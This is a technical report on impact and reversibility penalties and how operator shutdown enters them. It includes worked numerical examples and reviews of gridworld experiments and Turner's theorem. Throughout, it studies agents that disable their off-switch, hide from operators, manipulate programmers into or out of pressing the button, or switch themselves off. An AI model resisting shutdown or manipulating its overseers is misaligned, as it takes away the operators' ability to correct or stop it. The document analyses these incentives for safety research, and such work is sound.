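# Exempting operator shutdown from reversibility and impact penalties

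## What is an impact penalty, and where does shutdown enter it?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much its action changes things, compared with a baseline such as the agent doing nothing. Designers use it because they cannot list everything the agent should leave alone. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box has no reason to walk around a vase, and a general penalty for disturbing things gives it one. A reversibility penalty, which penalizes changes that are hard or impossible to undo, is one kind of impact penalty.

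Shutdown is an awkward case for any such penalty because few events change what an agent can do as much as switching it off, and some shutdowns are permanent. Yet the people responsible for an agent want to be able to stop it, so a penalty that gives it a reason to resist is worse than useless to them. Several proposals therefore add an exemption, meaning any rule that prevents shutdown from adding to the penalty, or prevents that added penalty from affecting what the agent chooses.

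Operator shutdown means that the people responsible for the agent switch it off. This is different from self-shutdown, in which the agent switches itself off without being asked. Disabling the switch means any action by which the agent prevents operator shutdown, such as cutting a wire or persuading the operators not to press the switch.

### Reward, policy and attainable utility

Most impact penalties come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. At each time step, the agent takes an action in the current state of the world, receives a reward, and the world moves to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. A discount factor, written γ and usually a little below 1, makes later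 rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γ<sup>*k*</sup>.

Attainable utility is the best expected score the agent could get on a given goal from a given situation if it pursued only that goal from then on. It measures the agent's ability to achieve the goal, whether or not the agent will actually pursue it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the everyday example of someone who goes hiking and can no longer reach the airport as quickly. The hiker's attainable utility for the goal "be at the airport soon" has dropped, even if they have no wish to fly.

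### Task reward minus a weighted deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) \;-\; \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the agent's action led to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and the weight $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts that distance.

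The penalty's weight has to be large enough to deter side effects but small enough to allow effects that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues use the examples of a robot that could break a vase by taking a short cut and a robot that has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible. Walking round the vase takes only a few seconds longer, so even a modest penalty outweighs the gain from the short cut. The same penalty still allows the second robot to break eggs, because it can't make an omelette otherwise and the reward for making one is larger than the penalty. An absolute ban on irreversible acts would have ruled out the omelette.

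An impact penalty uses a crude measure of change as a stand-in for what people care about. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about everything else. Designers can usually write down the task part. The rest is impractical to write out in full, but people have already arranged most places to suit themselves, so "don't change much" roughly approximates it. How rough the approximation is depends on the setting. In a system where small causes have large effects, even walking across a room makes the future diverge from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues argue that the designer must then choose between a high penalty weight, which leaves the agent doing nothing, and a low one, which allows real damage.

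### What counts as doing nothing

To apply the formula, the designer has to choose a baseline to compare the world with. This baseline is used to measure impact, and choosing it doesn't guarantee that the agent would do well there. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this distinction when it contrasts the literature on impact penalties with work that uses inaction as a standard for performance.

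Most baselines rely on a null action, the action that counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues assume a null action with the same effect as the agent being off for that one step. A robot vacuum cleaner that skips a turn and one that loses power for a second leave the carpet in the same condition. Unlike a null action, though, a shutdown also stops the agent from acting at later steps. Lindner and colleagues note that earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein instead compared the world with one in which nobody had ever deployed the agent. That world can differ from one where the agent is present but idle, because people react to its presence.

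Doing nothing can be harmful. Lindner and colleagues point out that for a car on a highway, it probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that if the null action at any moment on a winding road leads to a crash, a driving agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the baseline too.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works when only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld (a small world of squares) laid out as a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a hungry customer eats the dish that reaches the end of the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish before the customer can eat it. Agents penalised for lost reachability or for changes in attainable utility did this, and scored 0 on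 a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

Comparing against a history of inaction removes this fault. The baseline is now the world as it would be if the agent had taken the null action at every step since the start, and the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo something useful it has done. In another of the gridworlds, a vase rides toward the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction history, so every step on which it stays whole counts as a deviation and is penalized. An agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. Researchers call this offsetting, and nearly all the penalties that applied to lifting the vase in the first place produced it.

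Stepwise inaction, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares the agent's latest action with the null action at that same step and takes the past as given. The penalty for lifting the vase applies once, when the agent earns the reward, and the agent gains nothing by undoing the lift. The null action always has zero penalty. However, undoing an effect is sometimes good. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead counts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, so the agent then has no further reason to shut the door.

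An impact penalty must account for delayed effects. If an agent sets a vase on a moving belt, nothing has broken yet. By the time the vase falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline includes the fall and the agent isn't penalized. Rollouts fix this by simulating a run of null actions after the agent's choice and another after the null action, then comparing their outcomes.

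These experiments are good evidence that the faults exist and that changing the baseline can remove them. They are weaker evidence of how a penalty would perform in practice. The worlds are tiny, and Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalties using a measure of the designer's true preferences, which a real designer would not have. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on that measure.

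### Measuring lost and gained ability

The other half of the penalty is the measure of deviation. One could ask only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but then a single irreversible act uses up the whole charge, and after breaking one vase the agent may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability counts how much has become harder to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) \;=\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(\mathrm{Reach}(s'_t; x) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t; x),\; 0\big)$$

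The sum runs over all states $x$, and $|S|$ is the number of states. $\mathrm{Reach}(s; x)$ is the expected value of γ<sup>*N*</sup>, where *N* is the number of steps the best policy takes to get from $s$ to $x$. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ at 1, reachability is the probability of ever reaching $x$, and the penalty applies only to irreversible changes.

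A room with two vases has four possible arrangements if we leave out the robot's own position. While both vases are whole, the robot can bring about any of them. With γ set to 1, breaking one vase permanently puts two arrangements out of reach, for a deviation of 2/4. Breaking both leaves only one arrangement reachable and raises the deviation to 3/4, so the robot is still penalized for breaking the second vase.

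Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the proposal of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than the task that serve only to measure how an action changes what the agent could achieve. Write $Q_i(s,a)$ for the attainable utility on auxiliary goal $i$ once the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and ∅ for the null action. The agent's reward becomes

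$$R_{AUP}(s,a) \;=\; R(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the changes. Dividing by the denominator, which Turner and colleagues call the scale, keeps the penalty from depending on the units used to measure reward. The weight λ has the same function as β.

Suppose a factory robot could earn 10 on each of three auxiliary goals if it did nothing now and then pursued that goal. Spilling paint on the floor would cut these figures to 4, 9 and 10. The changes add up to 7. Dividing by the scale, 30, and multiplying by λ, 0.67 (the default in the experiments of Turner and colleagues), gives a penalty of about 0.16. The robot receives this penalty even if nobody has specified that people like clean floors. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary goals at random and found that as few as five could be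 enough, apparently because a mess that hampers one goal tends to hamper others.

The formulas also differ in whether they penalize gains in ability, and this is the difference that matters most for shutdown. Relative reachability, as originally defined, is a decrease-only penalty, which means it penalizes only losses of ability. AUP is an absolute penalty, which applies to both losses and gains. Both kinds penalize a cleaning robot for snapping its mop, but only an absolute penalty applies when the robot picks up a key to the supply cupboard, because the key lets it do more than before. Krakovna and colleagues observe that this choice is independent of the other design choices, so AUP can be made decrease-only and relative reachability can be made absolute.

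Penalizing a robot for becoming more capable also discourages useful improvements, which is partly why the decrease-only penalty is still used. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty on negative changes alone. The argument for penalizing gains as well is based on the off-switch.

### Three places where shutdown enters

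Shutdown first enters an impact penalty through the baseline. Suppose the operators are about to press the switch. If the agent does nothing, it will be off, so the penalty's inaction baseline is a future in which the agent can achieve nothing. Turner and colleagues imagine a factory robot that hides in this situation. Compared with deactivation, hiding raises its attainable utility on every auxiliary goal. A decrease-only penalty does not count this gain, while an absolute penalty counts all of it. Turner and colleagues therefore penalize gains, and gridworld experiments largely support their reasoning, provided the baseline is suitable and the agent looks far enough ahead. A starting-state baseline instead compares the agent with one that is still on, whatever the operators intend.

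The comparison also depends on the value assigned to the off state. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, every auxiliary goal has an attainable utility of zero once the episode has ended, since the agent can collect no more reward. An action that ends the episode therefore causes a loss equal to the entire scale, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the penalty is the full λ. Reaching the task's goal also ended the episode, so it incurred the same penalty as being switched off. This left the agent a net reward of 1 − λ for finishing, and at any λ above 1 it never finished.

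Giving the off state a value of zero is a modelling choice, though a natural one. A robot that is off cannot stack pallets, but the floor around it may stay clean, and a designer who scored "the floor is clean" by the condition of the floor would give the off state a high value on that goal. A similar question arises with relative reachability, because an agent that is off can no longer steer toward any state and so can reach almost none.

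Shutdown enters the penalty, lastly, through the set of available actions. Many gridworlds give the agent no way to switch itself off. If it has one, the penalty applies to self-shutdown as it does to any other action. When the operators had no plan to shut the agent down, self-shutdown takes every auxiliary goal from its full value to zero, and both decrease-only and absolute penalties count that drop. This is mostly desirable, because an agent that quits is no use, and quitting can increase its reward. Turner and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that learned to die on purpose before a level in which points were harder to score at first. The penalty is less desirable when the agent has detected a fault in itself and stopping would be the safe thing to do.

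One proposed fix for offsetting is to keep giving the agent its task reward for as long as the task remains done, so that it has no incentive to put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that this continuing reward gives the agent a new reason to prevent shutdown.

### The demands on a switch

Which behaviour should an exemption produce? Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the demands that most later work starts from. Their problem is more general than impact penalties. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that keeps running, so an agent capable enough to think of it has a reason to sabotage its shutdown code, block the button or manipulate the programmers. They ask for a utility function (a score over outcomes, whose expected value the agent maximises) that meets five conditions:

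- It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the shutdown button.
- It gives no incentive to prevent the press.
- It gives no incentive for the agent to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
- It gives an incentive to build successors, meaning other agents that the first agent builds or starts, only insofar as those obey shutdown commands too.
- In all other respects, the agent pursues the task that the programmers gave it.

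In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five conditions. The conditions are stricter than rules about conduct because they concern the agent's incentives. An agent that has an incentive to block the button fails the second condition even if it lacks the means to do so.

The ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed is the least obvious of the five. Soares and colleagues defend it with the case of an agent that values shutdown highly but cannot reach the button, and so might deliberately do harm to frighten the programmers into pressing it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the ban from a restatement of the problem, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. Both have a point, because Thorstad's agent reports a danger, while the one that worries Soares and colleagues creates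 it. The ban is worth keeping for judging exemptions, because an exemption reduces the penalty for shutdown and so might lead an agent to seek it.

Soares and colleagues also distrust penalties as a solution. If the programmers penalize deception or blocking the button, the agent still has its original reason to do those things, and it now also has a reason to find methods that the definition of the offence misses. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. An impact penalty is somewhat less vulnerable to this because it doesn't rely on a list of forbidden acts, and an absolute one penalizes any way of staying on that registers as a gain in attainable utility. But the task reward still gives the agent a reason to stay on, so it leaves the switch alone only if the penalty for interfering outweighs the reward it would gain.

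### A running example

The example below uses small numbers so that readers can check which is larger. It is a simplified variant of the off-switch cases of Turner and colleagues, with one decision and no map.

The agent acts once, choosing from three actions. The operators then press the switch with probability *p*, which the agent estimates correctly. Pressing the switch turns the agent off unless the agent has disabled it.

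| Action | What happens | Chance that the agent is on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wait (the null action) | The operators decide | 1 − *p* |
| Disable the switch | A press has no effect | 1 |
| Self-shutdown | The agent is off before the operators act | 0 |

The task is worth 1 if the agent stays on and 0 if it is off, so waiting does the task no harm as long as nobody presses. There are three auxiliary goals, and each of them is likewise worth 1 if the agent stays on and 0 if it is off. The penalty takes the change in attainable utility on each auxiliary goal, compared with waiting, averages the three changes and multiplies the result by 2:

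$$\text{score}(a) \;=\; \text{expected task value}(a) \;-\; 2 \cdot \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big|Q_i(a) - Q_i(\text{wait})\big|$$

This is the absolute version of the penalty. The decrease-only version replaces each term in the sum with $\max(Q_i(\text{wait}) - Q_i(a),\, 0)$. The penalty isn't divided by a scale because the goals already run from 0 to 1. Each value is an expectation over what the operators do after the agent's action, so the penalty includes the delayed effect of the press without a separate rollout. Later calculations on this example are original to this report unless a source is cited.

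## How do agents treat their off-switch when the penalty has no exemption?

Some impact penalties stop an agent from disabling its off-switch even without an exemption. Others leave it free to disable the switch, and one kind gives it an extra reason to. The running example shows the difference. Suppose the probability *p* that the operators press the switch is 0.95. An agent that waits has a 0.05 chance of staying on, so its expected task value and its attainable utility on each auxiliary goal are both 0.05.

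### The running example without an exemption

With a stepwise baseline and an absolute penalty, disabling the switch raises each auxiliary goal from 0.05 to 1. The average change of 0.95 gives a penalty of 1.9 and a score of 1 − 1.9 = −0.9. Self-shutdown lowers each goal from 0.05 to 0, for a penalty of 0.1 and a score of −0.1. Waiting has no penalty and scores 0.05, so the agent waits. Turner calculated the same two penalties in 2018, when first proposing AUP. The example was a robot in a row of three squares, and the robot estimated a 95 per cent chance that a person would switch it off.

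Operator shutdown costs this agent nothing. It is a large change compared with staying on, but the penalty compares each action with waiting, and an agent that waits will probably be off soon anyway. Other versions of the penalty give different results:

| Penalty (*p* = 0.95) | Wait | Disable the switch | Self-shutdown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | Disable |
| Stepwise inaction, absolute | 0.05 | −0.9 | −0.1 | Wait |
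| Stepwise inaction, decrease-only | 0.05 | 1 | −0.1 | Disable |
| Starting state, either kind | −1.85 | 1 | −2 | Disable |

A history of inaction gives the same scores as stepwise inaction here, because the agent makes only one decision.

The decrease-only agent's penalty is zero whether it waits or disables its off-switch, so only the task reward determines its choice. An exemption would not help, because operator shutdown already incurs no penalty for this agent.

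The starting-state agent is worse because its penalty compares outcomes with the start, when the agent was on. Waiting counts as an expected loss of 0.95 on each goal and incurs a penalty of 1.9, while disabling the switch preserves the starting values and incurs no penalty. With no penalty at all, disabling beats waiting by 0.95. The starting-state penalty widens the gap to 2.85, so two thirds of the agent's incentive to resist comes from the penalty that the designers added for safety.

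Under the stepwise absolute penalty, the agent leaves its off-switch alone whenever its estimated probability of shutdown, *p*, is above zero. Disabling the switch adds *p* to the expected task value and 2*p* to the penalty, so waiting always scores higher, though sometimes only slightly. At *p* = 0.001, waiting scores 0.999 and disabling scores 0.998. Turner also considered an agent that starts with this low estimate and then sees a person about to press the switch. Because the agent recalculates its baseline at each step, the new baseline is a future in which it is almost certainly off. Disabling the switch now incurs a penalty of about 1.9, and the agent still waits.

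The value of the task matters more than the odds of shutdown. If the task were worth 3 instead of 1, with the auxiliary goals unchanged, waiting would score 0.15 and disabling the switch would score 3 − 1.9 = 1.1. A weight of 2 keeps the agent from disabling the switch only while the task is worth less than twice as much as an auxiliary goal.

The same penalty also works poorly for self-shutdown. At *p* = 0.05, when the operators are unlikely to press the switch, self-shutdown incurs a penalty of 1.9 and scores −1.9, against 0.95 for waiting. An agent that finds a fault in itself that its operators haven't noticed therefore faces nearly the largest possible penalty for stopping. Even the best of these designs has this problem, which an exemption could fix.

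### The Correction test

Turner and colleagues tested these incentives in a gridworld called Correction. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The episode ends after two time steps unless the agent has disabled an off-switch by touching it. A yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown and turns red at shutdown. The agent can't reach the goal in time without disabling the switch, but doing so loses 2 points on a performance score that it never observes, so the best outcome is an unfinished task.

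The experimenters drew 30 auxiliary goals at random, each assigning a number between 0 and 1 to every state. A learning agent estimated the attainable utilities over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. Most of the other agents in the comparison were planners that used these estimates and a perfect model of the world. They chose actions by looking nine steps ahead and measured impact with rollouts that ran to step nine.

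Full AUP, with the stepwise baseline and an absolute penalty, left the switch alone. So did a variant that used a history of inaction as its baseline. An ordinary learning agent with no penalty disabled the switch, as did four kinds of penalized agent:

- relative reachability, which had a decrease-only penalty and a history of inaction as its baseline
- AUP with a decrease-only penalty
- AUP with a starting-state baseline
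- "model-free" AUP, the learning agent itself, which compared an action with only one step of inaction

None of the random goals was designed to protect the switch, but escaping shutdown raises nearly all of them at once.

A paralysed agent would also pass Correction, since passing requires only leaving the switch alone. But full AUP wasn't paralysed. With the same penalty weight, it completed its tasks without the side effects in the study's four other gridworlds, one of which the history-of-inaction variant failed by offsetting. The results didn't depend on the exact length of the look-ahead, as long as it covered the relevant events. Still, Correction has only about 19 states, and the planners had an exact model of their environment. The test is therefore good evidence of the incentives each penalty creates, but little evidence of whether an agent with a less accurate model would estimate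 the penalty correctly.

Relative reachability failed with its original design. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) states that the method would pass all five gridworlds with a stepwise baseline and an absolute penalty. This is an inference from how the AUP variants performed, since the thesis reports no run of that combination.

### Why one step of look-ahead is too short

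Model-free AUP failed even though it had the right baseline and an absolute penalty. Turner and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified case. There is one auxiliary goal, which pays 1 for every step on which the agent is on. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch at step 1 or step 2. At step 1, they give the attainable utilities of disabling the switch and of doing nothing as

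$$Q_{\text{on}}(s_1, \text{disable}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad Q_{\text{on}}(s_1, \varnothing) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.996, the value they used in the experiments, these come to 250 and 249. The difference is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250. After dividing by the scale and multiplying by the default λ of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.003, which is far too small to outweigh a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. (By the definition of this auxiliary goal, the agent is on at every step in both cases, so the difference should arguably be 0, which would make the problem slightly worse.)

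The two values are so close because attainable utility assumes the agent follows the best policy from then on. After one step of doing nothing, the best policy for staying on is to disable the switch at the next step, so the baseline already includes the benefit of avoiding shutdown.

The same thing happens in the running example if the agent gets two chances to disable the switch before the operators act. At the first chance, waiting has a value of 1 on every auxiliary goal in a one-step comparison, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second. Disabling it immediately is also worth 1, so the penalty is zero and the agent disables the switch. If it waited until the second chance, which is its last, the penalty for disabling the switch would be 1.9.

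The remedy is the rollout described in the previous section. If the agent does nothing at both chances, the operators probably switch it off, so the auxiliary values fall to 0.05 and the penalty for disabling the off-switch returns to 1.9.

Turner and colleagues attribute the failure of the starting-state variant to the same cause. Its baseline is the utilities attainable at the start of the episode, and the best policies from there also involve disabling the switch. Both agents therefore measure impact against a future in which they stay on. They left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, a weight at which the agent gains nothing by finishing its task.

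### A second test and a conflicting result

Krakovna and colleagues tested their own penalties in the same off-switch world, then called Survival Incentive. Their results agree with the Correction results on the choice between decrease-only and absolute penalties, but not on the starting-state baseline. The table below combines results from both experiments for penalties based on attainable utility or relative reachability. In Correction, the agents looked several steps ahead except where noted.

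| Baseline | Kind of penalty | Correction | Survival Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | Absolute | Left the switch alone | No result |
| Stepwise inaction, one-step comparison | Absolute | Disabled it | No result |
| Stepwise inaction | Decrease-only | Disabled it | No result |
| History of inaction | Absolute | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| History of inaction | Decrease-only | Disabled it | Disabled it |
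| Starting state | Absolute | Disabled it | Left the switch alone |
| Starting state | Decrease-only | No result | Left the switch alone |

Krakovna and colleagues have no stepwise results for this world because their method of calculating rollouts assumed a deterministic world, and this one was not deterministic.

Even after Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weights, agents with decrease-only penalties and a history of inaction as the baseline disabled the switch, so the agreement about decrease-only penalties is stronger than it may look. The result matches the running example, where the penalty for disabling the switch is zero whatever the weight. In the same experiment, the agent using relative reachability with an absolute penalty left the switch alone, which supports part of Turner's later claim about that measure.

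The cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, also passed with both baselines. When the baseline is a history of inaction, this is probably because the baseline agent has been switched off, and an agent that has destroyed its switch can no longer reach that state.

The penalty weight probably accounts for much of the disagreement about the starting state. Turner and colleagues fixed the weight, λ, at 0.67 for every world, and their starting-state agent would have passed with a λ above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each world. In the off-switch world, their procedure favours any weight that stops the agent from disabling the switch, even one so heavy that the agent has no reason to do anything. They could then use a lighter weight for the same penalty in the other worlds, where the agent had a task to finish.

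The two experiments also measured change differently. With a starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent's current state with the start at each step, without simulating what would happen next. They suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. An agent that disables the switch can never return to the starting state, where the switch worked, so it is penalized at every later step. Turner and colleagues' planners simulated waiting until after shutdown, when every auxiliary value is zero, so waiting also carried a large penalty. In the running example, the auxiliary goals depend only on whether the agent is on. The example therefore penalizes shutdown but not the destruction of the switch, so no penalty weight makes its starting-state agent wait.

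For this reason, the starting-state result in Survival Incentive only weakly supports that baseline. If the agent leaves the switch alone only because it couldn't restore the switch afterwards, the penalty protects the switch just as it would a vase or anything else the agent can't restore. A penalty that counts only irreversible changes would not apply to hiding from the operators for an afternoon, because that is reversible. A starting-state penalty also gives the agent a reason to interfere with ordinary events, as the sushi experiment showed, so it would be a poor choice even if it reliably protected the switch.

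Krakovna and colleagues warn that results can depend on how designers model shutdown. The split between decrease-only and absolute penalties did not appear in another gridworld, Safe Interruptibility, where an interrupted agent gets stuck in place while the episode continues. The split in the table therefore depends partly on treating shutdown as the end of the episode.

### Turner's 2018 theorem

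The gridworld results concern particular weights and maps. When first proposing AUP in 2018, Turner also proved that an agent won't disable its switch under a general condition. The theorem concerns an idealised agent that considers every utility function a computer could calculate, each scaled from 0 to 1 and equal to 0 when the agent is off. These functions are the auxiliary goals in an absolute penalty with a stepwise baseline.

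Turner set the penalty's weight using a reference action. The designers choose a small, harmless action, such as making one paperclip, and call its penalty the impact unit. They give the agent a budget of *N* impact units and divide any penalty by that budget to express it as a share of the total.

Suppose that avoiding shutdown is the best action for the agent's main goal, and that the agent expects to gain *U* in utility by staying on. The theorem states that the agent prefers doing nothing to avoiding shutdown whenever

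$$U \;<\; \frac{\text{Penalty}(\text{avoid})}{N \cdot \text{ImpactUnit}}$$

Utilities never exceed 1, so if the right-hand side is above 1, the agent leaves its switch alone whatever its main goal is. In the running example, the weight of 2 corresponds to a budget of 0.5. The penalty before weighting is 0.95, so the right-hand side is 1.9 and the condition holds. A task worth 3 would break this guarantee, because the theorem assumes that no outcome is worth more than 1.

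A companion result covers agents that were already safe. If an agent prefers doing nothing to both avoiding shutdown and shutting itself down, adding the penalty doesn't change this. Doing nothing always has zero penalty, and the penalty can't make the other two actions more attractive.

The impact unit must also be above zero. It can fall to zero when the agent is certain it will be off by the end of the period whatever it does, because then no action has any long-term effect on what it could achieve. For this case, Turner added a rule that gives every action except the null action a penalty of 1.01, more than any goal could be worth. An agent that is certain it will be shut down therefore does nothing until then.

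The proof only compares expected utilities. In effect, the theorem means that an agent won't avoid shutdown if the penalty is larger than the gain, so its practical value depends mostly on the size of the penalty. Turner argued, but did not prove, that a cautiously chosen budget would almost always make the penalty large enough, since an agent that is off can't pursue any goal. A real system would also have to estimate the penalty from a small sample of goals and an imperfect model. A poor estimate can make the penalty almost vanish even when the agent's ability to stay on is at stake, as happens with the one-step agent in Correction.

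In a later interview with Filan (2021), Turner said that AUP agents accept shutdown in the Correction test at many penalty levels, and that some variants could help a good deal with off-switches in some settings. Turner distinguished this from broader corrigibility, which includes not manipulating the people who might want to correct the agent, and advised against calling a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible.

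### A supervisor's signal or an obstacle

The theorem covers anything that might disable the agent, including events unrelated to its operators. Victoria Krakovna objected to this feature when Turner first proposed AUP. If the off-switch in the gridworld represents a supervisor's signal, the agent should leave it alone, but if it represents an obstacle, the agent should remove it. The map is the same under both readings, so the agent can't tell which is correct. A penalty on gains in ability makes it treat every threat to its operation as a supervisor's decision.

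The running example has the same ambiguity. Suppose the agent faces a bucket of water instead of the operators. The bucket has a 0.95 chance of falling on the agent and ruining it, and the agent can step aside instead of disabling the switch. The scores are still 0.05 for waiting and −0.9 for stepping aside, so the agent stays under the bucket. Without the penalty on gains, the agent would step aside, but it would also disable the off-switch in the original example.

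In the 2021 interview, Turner acknowledged a closely related problem with the stepwise baseline. The baseline is meant partly to let people respond to what the agent has done. If an action makes the operators want to correct the agent or switch it off, their response becomes part of what happens when the agent does nothing further, so the agent has no incentive to undo it. But Turner said the baseline doesn't distinguish this response from the wind in the open-door example. More generally, Turner expected impact penalties to have trouble when doing nothing would destroy the agent and it must make an irreversible choice quickly.

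Filan suggested two ways to draw the missing distinction. The agent could identify which parts of its surroundings are other agents, and then respect their actions while remaining free to counteract the wind. Or it could separate steps that are only a means to its goal, such as opening the door, from the goal itself. It would then undo the harmful effects of those steps but leave the results of achieving the goal in place. Turner thought either could work in practice but expected both to become messy and exploitable in unusual cases.

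Only the first of these proposals bears directly on the off-switch, and it doesn't solve the problem. A thief who switches off a delivery robot is also a person, while a timer that the operators set to cut the power is a machine carrying out their decision. The agent would need to know who decided to shut it down and whether that person had the authority to do so. An exemption for operator shutdown alone needs the same information, because otherwise it would also apply to the thief.

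A simpler answer is to control the agent's surroundings. The designers could run it in a secure server room, where almost nothing except its operators is likely to stop it, and accept that it will also do nothing to prevent the occasional accident. This wouldn't work for a delivery robot, which has to share the street with traffic and thieves.

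## What changes if shutdown is made the null action?

The simplest exemption is to make shutdown the null action. The null action always has zero penalty, so shutdown does too. The designers also don't have to determine who pressed the switch, because every shutdown is exempt, whether it comes from the operators, a thief or the agent itself.

The result depends on how long the null action leaves the agent off. Almost nothing changes if the agent is off for only one time step, but penalties on its abilities stop working if it is off permanently.

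### Off for one step

The null action of Krakovna and colleagues already amounts to being off for one step. In the running example, this means waiting, so the stepwise baseline's scores don't change. Self-shutdown still adds to the penalty, but operator shutdown doesn't.

A long run of such steps isn't the same as shutdown either, because an agent that idles through one of Turner and colleagues' nine-step rollouts keeps its abilities unless someone switches it off during the rollout.

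### Off for good

If the penalty instead compares every action with lasting shutdown, the baseline is an agent that is off, which has an attainable utility of 0 on every auxiliary goal. The divisor in the published AUP formula is the sum of the auxiliary values after the null action, so it is now 0 and the penalty is undefined. Turner and colleagues require a positive divisor, which rules this case out. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, uses the same divisor, so its version of the penalty is undefined too. If the divisor is only slightly above 0, the penalty is defined but can be very large. For example, if the off state were worth 0.01 on each goal, an agent that could earn 1 on each would incur a penalty of 99λ just for being on.

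Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action. If the mild action leaves the agent as likely to stay on as waiting does, its unscaled penalty is 3(1 − *p*). The division then works, but the agent chooses poorly. With λ at 0.67 and *p* at 0.05, waiting scores 0.28, disabling the switch scores 0.29 and self-shutdown scores 0, so the agent disables the switch. At *p* = 0.95, waiting scores −0.62 and disabling the switch scores −12.4, so the agent shuts itself down.

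The running example has no divisor. With lasting shutdown as the null action and the usual weight of 2, waiting scores (1 − *p*) − 2(1 − *p*), which is negative. The table gives the scores for any *p* between 0 and 1.

| Penalty, compared with lasting shutdown | Wait | Disable the switch | Self-shutdown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, weight 2 | −(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0 | Self-shutdown |
| Absolute, weight 0.5 | 0.5(1 − *p*) | 0.5 | 0 | Disable |
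| Decrease-only, any weight | 1 − *p* | 1 | 0 | Disable |

No penalty weight makes this agent wait. An action that leaves it on with probability *q* has an expected task value of *q* and a penalty of *q* times the weight. A weight above 1 favors the lowest possible *q*, so the agent switches itself off, while a weight below 1 favors the highest, so it disables the switch. Waiting always gives a *q* between these two. The choice could be less stark in a real task, since an agent might finish something valuable quickly and only then switch itself off.

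The absolute penalty also no longer measures change. When every comparison value is 0, the penalty is the sum of what the agent can still achieve, so it falls whenever the agent becomes less capable. The factory robot from earlier could earn 10 on each of three goals, or 4, 9 and 10 after spilling paint. When the baseline was idling, the spill added about 0.16 to the robot's penalty. With shutdown as the baseline and the divisor fixed at 30, idling incurs a penalty of 0.67 and spilling the paint incurs 0.51, so the robot now gains 0.16 by spilling it.

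A decrease-only penalty fails in a way that is harder to notice. No action can leave the agent less able than if it were off, so the penalty is zero for every action, including breaking vases and disabling the off switch. Relative reachability is only slightly better, for largely the same reason.

A related method makes the difference between idling and shutdown especially clear. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for staying able to do other tasks later. They imagine a reference agent that follows the baseline from the start of the episode. Both agents then try to reach the goal state of a randomly chosen future task, and the real agent earns extra reward only if both succeed. If nothing happens by chance, the reward for one such task is proportional to

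$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

where *n* is the number of steps the real agent needs and *n*′ is the number the reference agent needs. With γ at 0.99, *n* at 5 and *n*′ at 10, this comes to about 0.90. A reference agent that has merely been idle can set off for the goal, so the comparison works. A reference agent that has shut down for good never arrives, and the reward is 0 whatever the real agent has preserved or destroyed.

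### An AI that nobody turned on

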